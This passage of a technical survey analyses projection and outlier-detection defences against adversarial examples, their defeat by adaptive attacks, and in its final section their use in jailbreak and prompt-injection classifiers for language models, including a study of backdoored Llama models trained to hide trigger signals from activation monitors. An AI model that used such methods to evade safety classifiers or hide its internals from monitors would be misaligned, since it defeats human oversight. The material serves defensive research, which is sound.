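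The form of the attacker's loss function can determine whether an attack works. Another detector switched off random units in the network and flagged images whose classification varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first combined the detector's score with the class scores in a single function, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images because the two kinds of score changed at such different rates that no constant balanced them. They then looked for images that many copies of the network, each with random units switched off, would misclassify in the same way, and succeeded 98% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failure to evade their own detector is therefore weak evidence that it was secure.

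### The defeat of MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines detection with a nonlinear form of projection, using autoencoders trained only on ordinary images for both. One or more detectors reject an image if its reconstruction error is too large. If they accept it, another autoencoder, the reformer, replaces the image with its reconstruction before classification. The detectors are meant to catch large changes, and the reformer to remove small ones. For CIFAR-10, MagNet also rejects an image if the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction differ too much.

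Meng and Chen set each reconstruction-error detector's threshold to reject at most 0.1% of ordinary validation images on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. The defence reduced clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images therefore rose by 40%, although Meng and Chen describe both losses in accuracy as small.

MagNet worked very well against an oblivious attacker. The undefended networks misclassified every image altered by the Euclidean Carlini-Wagner attack. With MagNet, the system rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of the altered images on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

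Even this success depended on which attack the oblivious attacker chose. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) added a penalty on the sum of absolute pixel changes to the Carlini-Wagner loss. The penalty sets small, unimportant changes to zero and concentrates the attack on fewer pixels. Without using any knowledge of MagNet, this attack got past it on about 90% of MNIST images and 80% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

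The comparison has two weaknesses. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the original paper's strong results, so their copy of MagNet may have been easier to fool. Their attack also made larger changes than the ordinary attack, with a mean Euclidean distance of 2.8 on MNIST compared with 1.5.

Meng and Chen did not claim security against white-box attackers, and reported that an attack through the reformer always succeeded. They instead assumed an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its parameters. To take advantage of this, they trained eight autoencoders to differ from one another, and the system chose one at random as the reformer. Attacks designed for one autoencoder almost always failed against the other seven, and accuracy under attack was about 80%.

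That figure is roughly what random choice alone would produce. The attacker guessed the right autoencoder one time in eight, and those attacks almost always succeeded. In the other seven cases the system was right about 92% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of about 81%. The attacker in this test also did not try to fool several autoencoders at once.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, made that attempt. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and searched for images that would fool all of them. Write Rⱼ(x′) for the reconstruction by the j-th reformer, and Dⱼ and τⱼ for the score and threshold of the j-th detector. They minimised

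‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The attackers also tested their images more strictly than necessary, to make them more likely to fool autoencoders the attackers had never seen. They used detectors that rejected 1% of ordinary images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's, and required the wrong class to win by a small margin.

| Dataset | Attack success on MagNet | Mean distortion without defence | Mean distortion with MagNet |
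|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class for each of 1,000 test images. MagNet increased the distortion needed by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, but the attacks still succeeded almost every time. Keeping the parameters secret made little difference because autoencoders trained for the same task tend to accept and reconstruct the same images.

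The paper also tested APE-GAN, a defence that uses a generative network to turn adversarial images back into ordinary ones. The standard attack, run through that network, succeeded every time. The adversarial images were on average 4.3 from the originals and the network's outputs were 5.8 away, so the defence enlarged the change. Principal component projection cannot do this, because Pδ is never longer than δ.

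### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers turned to detection partly because rejecting a suspicious input seems easier than classifying it correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that the two tasks are closely linked. If a system can reliably either reject or correctly classify inputs under any attack of size ε, then there is a classifier that never rejects an input and is about as reliable against attacks of size ε/2.

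The proof constructs this classifier. Given a possibly altered input x′, it searches all points within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label the original system gives that point. Suppose x′ came from a clean input x by a change of at most ε/2:

- The search always finds an accepted point, because x itself lies within range and the system accepts and correctly classifies it.
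- Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and x′ is within ε/2 of x, so the point is at most ε from x.
- By assumption, the system either rejects a point that close to x or gives it the right label. The search returned an accepted point, so its label is right.

The converse also holds under the usual norms. Given a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2, a detector can reject every input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. This detector withstands attacks of size ε. The point halfway between the clean and altered inputs is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly, and the detector accepts the altered input only if the classifier gives it that same label.

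We can use this result to check the performance reported for MagNet. Meng and Chen reported that on CIFAR-10, MagNet correctly handled all images altered by the fast gradient sign method at a maximum-norm distortion of 0.05, and 86.8% of clean images. If it had done as well against every attack of that size, a classifier would exist that is right on at least 86.8% of images under any attack of size 0.025. The adversarially trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues used for comparison in 2020 had an accuracy of 40% or more at 0.031. A claim that strong needs much better evidence than a test with oblivious attacks. Tramèr applied the same check to 13 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

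The proof rules out a robust detector only for tasks on which no classifier, however slow, could be robust at half the distance. The classifier in the proof has to search every point in a high-dimensional ball, which is far too slow in general. An efficient robust detector could therefore exist even if no efficient classifier has the corresponding robustness.

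## Whether adversarial changes lie outside the directions that data occupy

Projection and residual detection share a premise: the changes that fool a classifier lie mostly outside the directions in which ordinary data vary. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists this as one of several rival explanations of adversarial examples. Another blames features that predict the class well but fail under small changes. Attacks confined to the principal subspace also work, so the premise cannot hold without exception. How far it holds, and what projection achieves, depends on the direction:

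- Along empty directions the training data do not vary at all. Dropping them costs no accuracy and stops every attack that relies on them.
- Some low-variance directions help to tell the classes apart. Dropping them stops attacks along them, but the classifier then makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.
- Projection keeps the high-variance directions, so an attacker can still use them.

### Empty directions

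The clearest theoretical support for projection comes from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They study a network with m hidden units, which decides between two classes by the sign of

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

The inputs have d coordinates, and all the training data lie exactly in a linear subspace of d − ℓ dimensions, leaving ℓ directions in which the data have no component. Gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights wᵢ, which start as random normal numbers with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen at random.

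Every update to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the part of wᵢ outside the data's subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training. An attacker can exploit this part just as they can exploit the untrained weights on MNIST's black border pixels.

Melamed and colleagues prove that the network's gradient is steep in the empty directions. If k of the m hidden units are active at an input, the part of the gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

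√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For 784-pixel images in a 32-dimensional subspace, with half the units active, this is 0.49. A matching upper bound gives 0.98.

A steep gradient does not guarantee that a small change can flip the verdict, because hidden units may switch on or off along the way. A second theorem closes this gap for networks with few hidden units. It shows that one direction outside the subspace works for every input in the subspace, and only the sign and length of the change depend on the input. The length is at most

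8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units that push the score towards the other class. If k′/m and ℓ/d stay fixed as d grows, the bound depends only on the network's output. For the training inputs nearest the boundary, that output grows far more slowly than the length of the input, so the change becomes relatively tiny.

The theorem is less informative for inputs the size of real images. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which for 784 pixels allows at most three hidden units. If one of the three counts towards k′, the bound is about 34 times the output, whereas an input with coordinates of about 1 has a length of 28. Melamed and colleagues regard the limit on hidden units as a weakness of their proof technique, and they found the same vulnerability in experiments on deeper networks.

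They also prove that two simple remedies flatten the gradient in the empty directions. One is to start with smaller weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient outside the subspace is at most β√(2kℓ/m) long, so halving β halves the bound. The other is to penalise large weights. With learning rate η and penalty λ, every training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.001, about 3,700 steps reduce the bound for 784 pixels to 1/√d, or 0.036. Both proofs concern the gradient, not the distance to the decision boundary.

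Projection reduces this part of the gradient to exactly zero without reducing accuracy. The two remedies are alternatives to projection, but all three do little against attacks inside the subspace. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto 32 principal components and trained a three-layer network on the result. Smaller starting weights forced attackers to make larger changes, both when they were confined to directions outside the subspace and when they could move in any direction. The smaller weights made almost no difference to attacks inside the subspace.

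It is also unclear how many directions are empty in real data. Melamed and colleagues point out that 98 components account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. But the remaining components have some variance, so training slowly adjusts the weights along them, and the theorem is at best an approximation for CIFAR-10. MNIST does have completely empty directions because its images have black borders.

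### Low-variance directions that carry information

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, attacks on CIFAR-10 restricted to low-variance directions needed roughly four times the maximum-norm distortion to succeed about as often as unrestricted attacks. People could still easily recognise the altered images.

Removing the low-variance directions also removes some information about the class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that this is typical, because adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the class. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an input x into a number. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input.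 A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Their main experiment tested whether such features generalise. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance. The small changes must therefore have contained information that also applies to unaltered images.

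This explains why a defence can lose accuracy by removing the features that attackers exploit. Steunou and colleagues interpret their trade-off this way, suggesting that extra components expose the classifier to more features that may be non-robust. But non-robust features are not defined by their variance, so one can lie along the first principal component.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

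A simple model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) shows how that can happen. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used it to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has n weak features, each equal to ηy plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

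With p = 0.95, n = 2,500 and η = 0.06, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all the weak features has mean 0.06y and standard deviation 0.02. The sign of that average gives the wrong label only 0.13% of the time, compared with 5% for the strong feature. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.12 can barely affect the strong feature, but can shift the average to −0.06y, which makes its sign wrong almost every time.

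No cleverer classifier can escape this. After the attack, the weak features of a positive input have the same distribution as those of an unaltered negative one. The two inputs are indistinguishable if their strong features also match, so any classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. They differ only in how common they are, by a factor of at most p/(1 − p). A classifier with clean error e therefore has an accuracy under attack of at most

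e · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a clean error of 0.13% limits accuracy under attack to about 2.6%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

In this example, a defender who kept only the first principal component would keep the weak features' signal, which the attack reverses, and lose most of the strong feature's signal, which survives the attack. The weak features all shift together with the label, so the data have a variance of 10 along their common direction, compared with 1 along the strong feature. The first principal component has a variance of about 10.7 and lies mostly along that common direction.

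The result also depends on how one measures distortion. Changing 2,500 features by 0.12 each has a Euclidean length of 6, while reversing the strong feature takes a change of length 2, so the average of the weak features is harder to attack under a Euclidean limit. High variance predicts robustness better under the Euclidean norm than under the maximum norm.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in real image data. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is then perfectly accurate, and no change shorter than r can change its output, because the altered input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

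Yang and colleagues measured the distances between differently labelled images in several standard datasets, and found that they were well above the distortion that attackers usually allow themselves. This is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because the normally distributed noise in their model makes the two classes overlap. However, applying the nearest-class rule requires every possible member of each class, and a defender has only a sample. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the observed trade-off to training methods that don't produce smooth enough classifiers or don't generalise well enough.

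Projection can also cause two classes that are 2r apart in the full space to overlap in the principal subspace. No classifier of the projected inputs can then be perfectly accurate, even without adversarial changes.

### High-variance directions and the surface of the data

Many researchers describe natural images as lying near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. An attack can leave this surface while staying within the principal subspace, so evidence that attacks leave the surface does not show that projection would remove them, although it is often taken as support for projection. If the data form a circle in a plane, for example, the principal subspace is the whole plane. An attacker can move a point from the circle to its centre, far from all the data, without creating any residual for projection to remove.

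For images, the principal subspace can have far more dimensions than the surface on which the data lie. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images in one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 intrinsic dimensions. A defender who keeps 216 components, enough for 95% of the variance, would then leave roughly 200 directions at each image that lead off the surface but stay inside the principal subspace.

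Attacks can also succeed without leaving the surface. Stutz, Hein and Schiele reported in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019) that standard attacks tend to leave it. But when they searched only among the outputs of a model that generates realistic images, they still found images that fooled the classifier. They concluded that these are ordinary generalisation errors, in which the classifier gets an image wrong although it resembles the training data. Neither projection nor a perfect detector of unnatural images would stop them.

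An attacker who does not know the target network may even prefer to stay close to the surface on which the data lie. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the parts of a change that leave this surface depend on quirks of the substitute network used to craft the attack, and so fail to transfer to other networks. It proposes suppressing those parts during the attack with simple operations such as resizing the image.

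The most direct evidence about high-variance directions is a small experiment in *Projected Randomized Smoothing*. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to a fixed limit, and a second limit restricted the Euclidean length of the part of the change along the high-variance components. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack for networks with randomised smoothing alone and for networks with both smoothing and projection.

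| Length allowed along high-variance components | No projection, pixel limit 8/255 | No projection, pixel limit 16/255 | Projection, either pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 71% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 50% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 28% | 35% |

With projection, doubling the pixel limit made no difference, as the theory predicts. But allowing adversarial changes a length of 1.0 along the high-variance components cut accuracy by 44 points, and projection then improved accuracy by only one point at a pixel limit of 8/255. That limit permits a total Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so an ordinary attacker could easily reach 1.0.

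### Measuring the dimension of adversarial changes

Several recent papers measure how many dimensions adversarial changes occupy, but their definitions of dimension differ. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat the change to an image as a matrix of pixel values and measure how close it is to a low-rank matrix, one built from a few row and column patterns. Using 1,000 images, they rebuilt Carlini-Wagner changes from only the largest 20% of each matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of those patterns. The median length of the changes rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

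A change can have low rank in this sense and still lie outside the principal subspace. For example, altering a single border pixel gives a matrix of rank one, but on MNIST that change lies almost entirely in directions where the data barely vary. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof, based on the fact that each gradient step combines at most as many vectors as there are classes. But those vectors change as the input moves, so the proof limits the dimension of each step, not of the whole attack.

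Their attacks give stronger evidence that harmful directions have a common structure. They trained an autoencoder on gradients from a different network and different images, then used it to restrict the search of an attacker who could see only the target's decisions. Against a vision transformer, a type of image network, this reduced the median distortion from 1.63 to about 1.1. The attacker benefited from searching fewer dimensions, which came from networks' gradients rather than from the variance of images. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly found that attacks on a more compressible network concentrate on a few directions to which its weights respond strongly.

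A single image has many directions in which a small change can fool a classifier. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images and searched for the smallest change to each that would fool a CIFAR-10 network, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction, and the boundary usually stayed close in random directions between those they had found. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points, and it means that a defence that removes only a few of these directions leaves the attacker many others that work nearly as well.

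Salvatore and colleagues measured the region that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. From the variances λᵢ of the resulting images along their own principal components, they calculated an effective dimension called the participation ratio:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This measure of dimension equals 1 if all the variance lies along one component and d if it is spread evenly over all d components. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values, down to about 250.

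Salvatore and colleagues infer that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every image, which would explain why adversarial examples are so common. But the link they find between robustness and lower dimension is partly a product of their method. The method starts from random noise, which already has a participation ratio close to the maximum. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a small change, so the final images are still mostly noise. A robust network requires a larger change, so the ratio can fall further.

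None of these four papers reports the number that would test the premise directly, which is the share of a successful change's squared length that lies in the principal subspace:

‖Pδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

If 216 components are kept on CIFAR-10, a random change would have an expected 7% of its squared length within them. A lower share for attacks on undefended networks would support the premise that adversarial changes lie outside the directions that data occupy, and a much higher one would undermine it. But where adversarial changes lie depends on the classifier as well as the data. Even a low share would describe only undefended networks, because an attacker who faces projection moves inside the principal subspace.

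### What projection can guarantee

Projection blocks every change outside the principal subspace, but a guarantee against changes inside it has to come from another method, such as randomised smoothing. If a share p₁ of the noisy copies of an input falls in the most common class and a share p₂ in the runner-up, the verdict is safe against every Euclidean change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

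where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius R is 0.32. More noise gives a larger radius if the shares stay the same, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, use projection to ease this trade-off. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n directions has a typical length of σ√n, which falls to σ√k if the noise is confined to k directions. The defender can therefore raise σ by a factor of up to √(n/k) without increasing the noise's total length. Keeping 200 of the 1,024 components in each colour channel allows a factor of 2.26. The best results came from half that factor, which made the noise 13% stronger in each retained direction but half as long in total as the unprojected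 noise.

Ordinary smoothing and the projected version both also used adversarial training. Requiring at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images to be classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of 1.0 reduced clean accuracy to about 50% with ordinary smoothing, but only to about 65% with projection. At very small radii ordinary smoothing did better, because projection itself reduces accuracy somewhat.

Awasthi and colleagues also convert the Euclidean guarantee into one for the maximum norm. They divide the radius by the largest Euclidean length that a change of maximum norm 1 can have after projection. Without projection, this length is √3,072, or 55.4. They searched for subspaces that make it smaller and found one where it is 30.2, so a Euclidean radius of 1.0 gives a maximum-norm radius of 0.033 instead of 0.018. The maximum-norm radius applies to the image's frequency coefficients, not to its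 pixels.

The guarantee in *Projected Randomized Smoothing* limits only the part of a change that lies inside the principal subspace. The choice of subspace matters, since projecting onto 450 principal components generally gave better guarantees than projecting onto 1,500 random directions.

The paper reports the size of the guaranteed regions mainly as volumes, from which a radius can be calculated. For ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10, the median guaranteed volume equals that of a ball of radius about 0.50, and the radii inside the principal subspace were similar. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image, alters each pixel value by just over 2 steps on a 256-step scale. The usual attack limit of 8 steps per value allows a change more than three times as long.

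## Projection and subspace detectors in language-model safety classifiers

A prompt has no equivalent of a limit of 8 steps per pixel value. Text consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and a writer can replace a token but can't change it slightly. More importantly, someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot doesn't have to keep the prompt close to an original, and can use any wording that still gets a useful answer.

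### What takes the place of distortion

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) separates the goal of a request from its framing, the way the prompt presents that goal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it should refuse. Its writer keeps the goal and can vary the framing freely. Farzam and colleagues had a language model rewrite known jailbreaks and harmless prompts with new goals or new framings. Together with the goals stated without any framing, this gave 6,269 prompts. Two prompts with the same harmful goal may have few words in common, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes.

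A request disguised well enough to pass the filter may also confuse the model, which then gives a harmless or worthless answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, therefore estimate the share of attempts that both pass the filter and get the harmful answer. Researchers testing image classifiers plot attack success against distortion, and those testing text filters can similarly plot how many attacks still work as the attacker tries harder to avoid detection.

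An attacker can replace any successful change to an image with the part of it that lies in the principal subspace. This argument against projection doesn't apply directly to text. Text is discrete, so a prompt writer usually can't make the same replacement, because there may be no text whose numerical representation is exactly that point. But the writer can choose from an enormous number of texts, and one of them may well be classified as harmless. Randomised smoothing doesn't help much either, because it guarantees a result only within a certain radius of a given representation, and the attacker can use text whose representation lies outside that radius.

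The earlier results on distortion still apply to image-moderation classifiers, which block forbidden pictures, because an attacker can change the pixels slightly without changing what the picture shows. Some recent detectors for altered images also use principal components, though not to remove anything from the image. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) scores how well an image matches each of a set of text prompts, then combines the scores along their first principal component, which it estimates from only 200 clean images.

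### Where a projection could sit

A text filter can apply a projection to two kinds of vector, or list of numbers. The first is an embedding, which a separate model produces to represent a whole text. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a harmful-prompt classifier built on embeddings. The second is the guarded model's own activations, often those at the last token of the prompt, which can reflect everything before it. Gemma-3-4b, a small model, has 2,560 of these activations per token in each of its 34 layers.

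Papers on safety classifiers use principal components for different purposes. Some discard all other directions before classification, as the projection defence does. Others measure how poorly a prompt fits the principal components of ordinary prompts and flag outliers. Many use the components only to plot data, not to defend the classifier.

*Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) is an example of the last use. It plots embeddings of ordinary prompts and of prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions. The first principal component holds only 13% to 16% of the variance, depending on the embedding model, so classes that overlap along it may still be easy to separate in the full space. Conversely, a clear gap in one plot does not show that a detector will work on new attacks. *TERM* (2026) plots how a prompt's representation changes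 from layer to layer, using principal components for some figures and another method for the rest. Different families of jailbreak occupy different regions, and some overlap with harmless prompts.

How well a plot of the principal components separates attacks from other prompts also depends on how many attacks it includes. *Watch the Weights* (2025) studied a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Principal components separated the triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. If a group makes up a share π of the data and its mean lies at distance m from the mean of the rest, the gap adds π(1 − π)m² to the variance along the line between the two means. This amount is tiny for a rare group, so the gap has little influence on the top components. A defender who has seen few attacks therefore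 can't rely on those components to reveal them.

### Discarding directions

Keeping only a few dozen principal components usually reduces a trained text classifier's accuracy only slightly. In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) compared six embedding models on comments in three languages. They trained a classifier on hateful and neutral comments, and a one-class detector on hateful comments alone. The table shows accuracy for one of these embedding models, which represents each comment as 1,024 numbers.

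| Language | Two classes, all numbers | Two classes, 64 components | One class, all numbers | One class, 64 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 79.07% | 78.05% | 60.02% | 57.64% |
| Russian | 92.19% | 91.74% | 80.82% | 75.28% |
| English | 76.95% | 77.21% | 64.22% | 56.63% |

Across all six embedding models, the two-class classifier lost at most 1.4 percentage points and in a few cases gained slightly. The one-class detector lost up to 8.7 points, likely because it builds a separate histogram for each of the 64 components and cannot learn which ones matter, whereas the two-class classifier can learn this from the labels.

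Detectors of machine-written text show the same pattern. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found almost no difference between classifiers that used 100 components of a model's activations and those that used all of them. It presents the projection as a way to save memory and computation. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) tested whether removing components improved accuracy and generalisation to new kinds of text. Removing those with low or average variance did no harm, but it did not significantly improve results for any of three models. Removing the quarter of components with the highest variance worsened results for all three.

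*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector in which projection is one of several settings. The detector compares a prompt's activations in each layer with those of about 65,000 known harmless and malicious inputs. Its score is the share of malicious inputs among the nearest few, averaged over a range of layers. Before the comparison, the detector can project each layer's activations onto 64, 128, 256 or 512 principal components, or leave them as they are. Azov and colleagues chose the setting that missed the fewest attacks on validation data while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless inputs.

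That procedure selected projection for text in all three models, with 64, 128 and 512 components, but selected no projection for images. The gain in detection from projecting may be small, since for images on Gemma-3 a version with 64 components performed almost as well as the selected version without projection. The 64-component version also cut the comparison time from about a second to less than 50 milliseconds.

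The best version had an F1 score of 0.87 on test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Results varied greatly between models. The detector missed all 140 attacks from one set of images with Gemma-3 but none with Phi-3.5. The test attacks came from public collections, so these figures measure performance against attackers who are not trying to evade this detector.

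The false positive rate did not stay at 0.1% either. It reached 6% for text on Gemma-3 and 11% for images on Phi-3.5. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a term for this error. Let F(t) be the share of harmless prompts with scores up to t in the data used to set the threshold, and G(t) the same share in new data. The change in harmless prompts can raise the false positive rate by at most

γ = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|

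A threshold set without knowledge of future traffic therefore cannot guarantee a limit on false alarms. Attacks can also change. In the same paper, classifiers that read a model's internal signals separated harmful from harmless prompts on familiar data with an AUROC of about 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. For scores built from 20 randomly chosen attention heads (the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another), the lowest AUROC across nine unfamiliar kinds of data averaged 0.60.

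No published study appears to have put a projection defence in front of a harmful-prompt classifier and then attacked the two together. The hate-speech and machine-text studies measure how much projection reduces performance but not how much it helps under attack, and SALLIE's results don't isolate projection's effect on evasion.

*Reflex-Guard* hints at what such a test might find. It reports that strings of characters added to a harmful request mostly act as noise, because the request still dominates the embedding. Harmless framing, by contrast, moves the embedding towards the area between harmful and harmless prompts. Projection might remove some of the noise, but it would do little about the framing if the difference between harmful and harmless requests lies along directions that the defender has to keep, as seems likely.

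### Scoring outliers

Detectors that look for outliers in activations use several related scores. Reconstruction error and the whitened residual, which divides each squared coordinate by its usual variance, cover only the discarded components. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the whitened terms over all components, including the first k, so it can also detect an unusual position inside the principal subspace.

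This approach was applied to text before chatbot filters existed. Some earlier detectors compressed a text classifier's internal features with kernel principal component analysis, which performs principal component analysis after a non-linear transformation of the data, and flagged texts in regions where ordinary ones were rare. They were built for attacks that replace a few words of an existing text, which are much more like attacks on images than freely written jailbreaks are.

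FrameShield, a detector by Farzam and colleagues, comes closest to residual detection. A small network splits the guarded model's activations into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. FrameShield computes the principal components of the framing vectors for about 1,200 harmless prompts and keeps enough components to explain 80% of the variance. It then flags a prompt if its whitened residual exceeds the 95th percentile. The whitened residual is essentially the statistic used by Hendrycks and Gimpel's image detector, which Carlini and Wagner defeated.

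On the rewritten prompts, the detector's accuracy across eight models ranged from 58% to 82% when it read the last layer, and from 74% to 94% when example attacks were used to choose the layer. An earlier detector, JBShield, scored between 59% and 75%. The last-layer version did worst on Llama-2, with an accuracy of 58% and an F1 score of 0.70. If half of the test prompts were harmful, these scores imply that it caught nearly all of them but also flagged about four fifths of the harmless ones, far more than the 5% that the threshold should allow.

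A second comparison, on the original jailbreaks, looks better for FrameShield but is hard to interpret. On Llama-3 its accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.60 for Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify harmful text. But Llama Guard's F1 score of 0.75 is exactly what an accuracy of 0.60 gives on a test with only harmful prompts. FrameShield's F1 score of 0.86, combined with its accuracy, implies that at most about a fifth of its test prompts were harmful. If the tests differed in this way, the two accuracies are not directly comparable. Farzam and colleagues' main experiments vary the framing widely but do not include an attacker who adapts the framing to FrameShield.

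#### A model trained to hide

*SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) presents Safety-Net, a system that combines several outlier detectors and flags a case if any one of them flags it. The detectors use principal components, an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which compresses each input to a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers) and the Mahalanobis distance. They learn only from harmless cases. The harmful cases come from backdoored versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, which produce harmful text when a trigger appears in the prompt.

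The adversary here is the model, not a person rewording prompts. Chaudhary and Barez trained the models to hide the internal signs of the trigger, first without targeting any particular detector and then targeting an autoencoder. The table shows the share of harmful cases that each detector caught from Llama-3's activations, and the AUROC of the combined system.

| Training to hide | Principal components | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Any detector | AUROC, combined |
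|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0.66 |
| General | 11% | 17% | 17% | 100% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Against an autoencoder | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |

Principal components were almost useless on this model before it was trained to evade detection, although they caught 99% of harmful cases on Llama-2. They initially did little better on Llama-3's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, catching 19% of harmful cases. They caught 96% after the general training and 6% after the training against an autoencoder. The general training had evidently moved what distinguished harmful cases into directions that the principal components could detect, while hiding it from other detectors elsewhere.

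The Mahalanobis distance held up best, plausibly because it covers every direction. Chaudhary and Barez conclude that a system should combine detectors with different blind spots. But a system that raises an alarm whenever any detector fires also raises every detector's false alarms. If a detector gives only yes-or-no answers and catches every harmful case, an AUROC of 0.66 means it also flags 68% of harmless cases. Chaudhary and Barez use "accuracy" to mean the share of harmful cases caught, so their headline figure of 96% does not count false alarms.

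These tests are only partly adaptive. The models never trained against all four detectors together, and newly trained autoencoders still caught every case even after the models had trained against an autoencoder. This last result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong detector.

### Classifying a projection of each layer

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, reduce each layer's activations to 20 numbers and train a classifier on them. They stack the activations of N prompts, each with T tokens and d numbers per token, into a three-dimensional array and approximate it by a sum of 20 simple patterns:

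X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ

Each pattern is the product of a list of N numbers for the prompts, a list of T for the token positions and a list of d for the activations. The prompt lists supply the 20 features. For a new prompt with activations x, the system computes

z = Wᵀx

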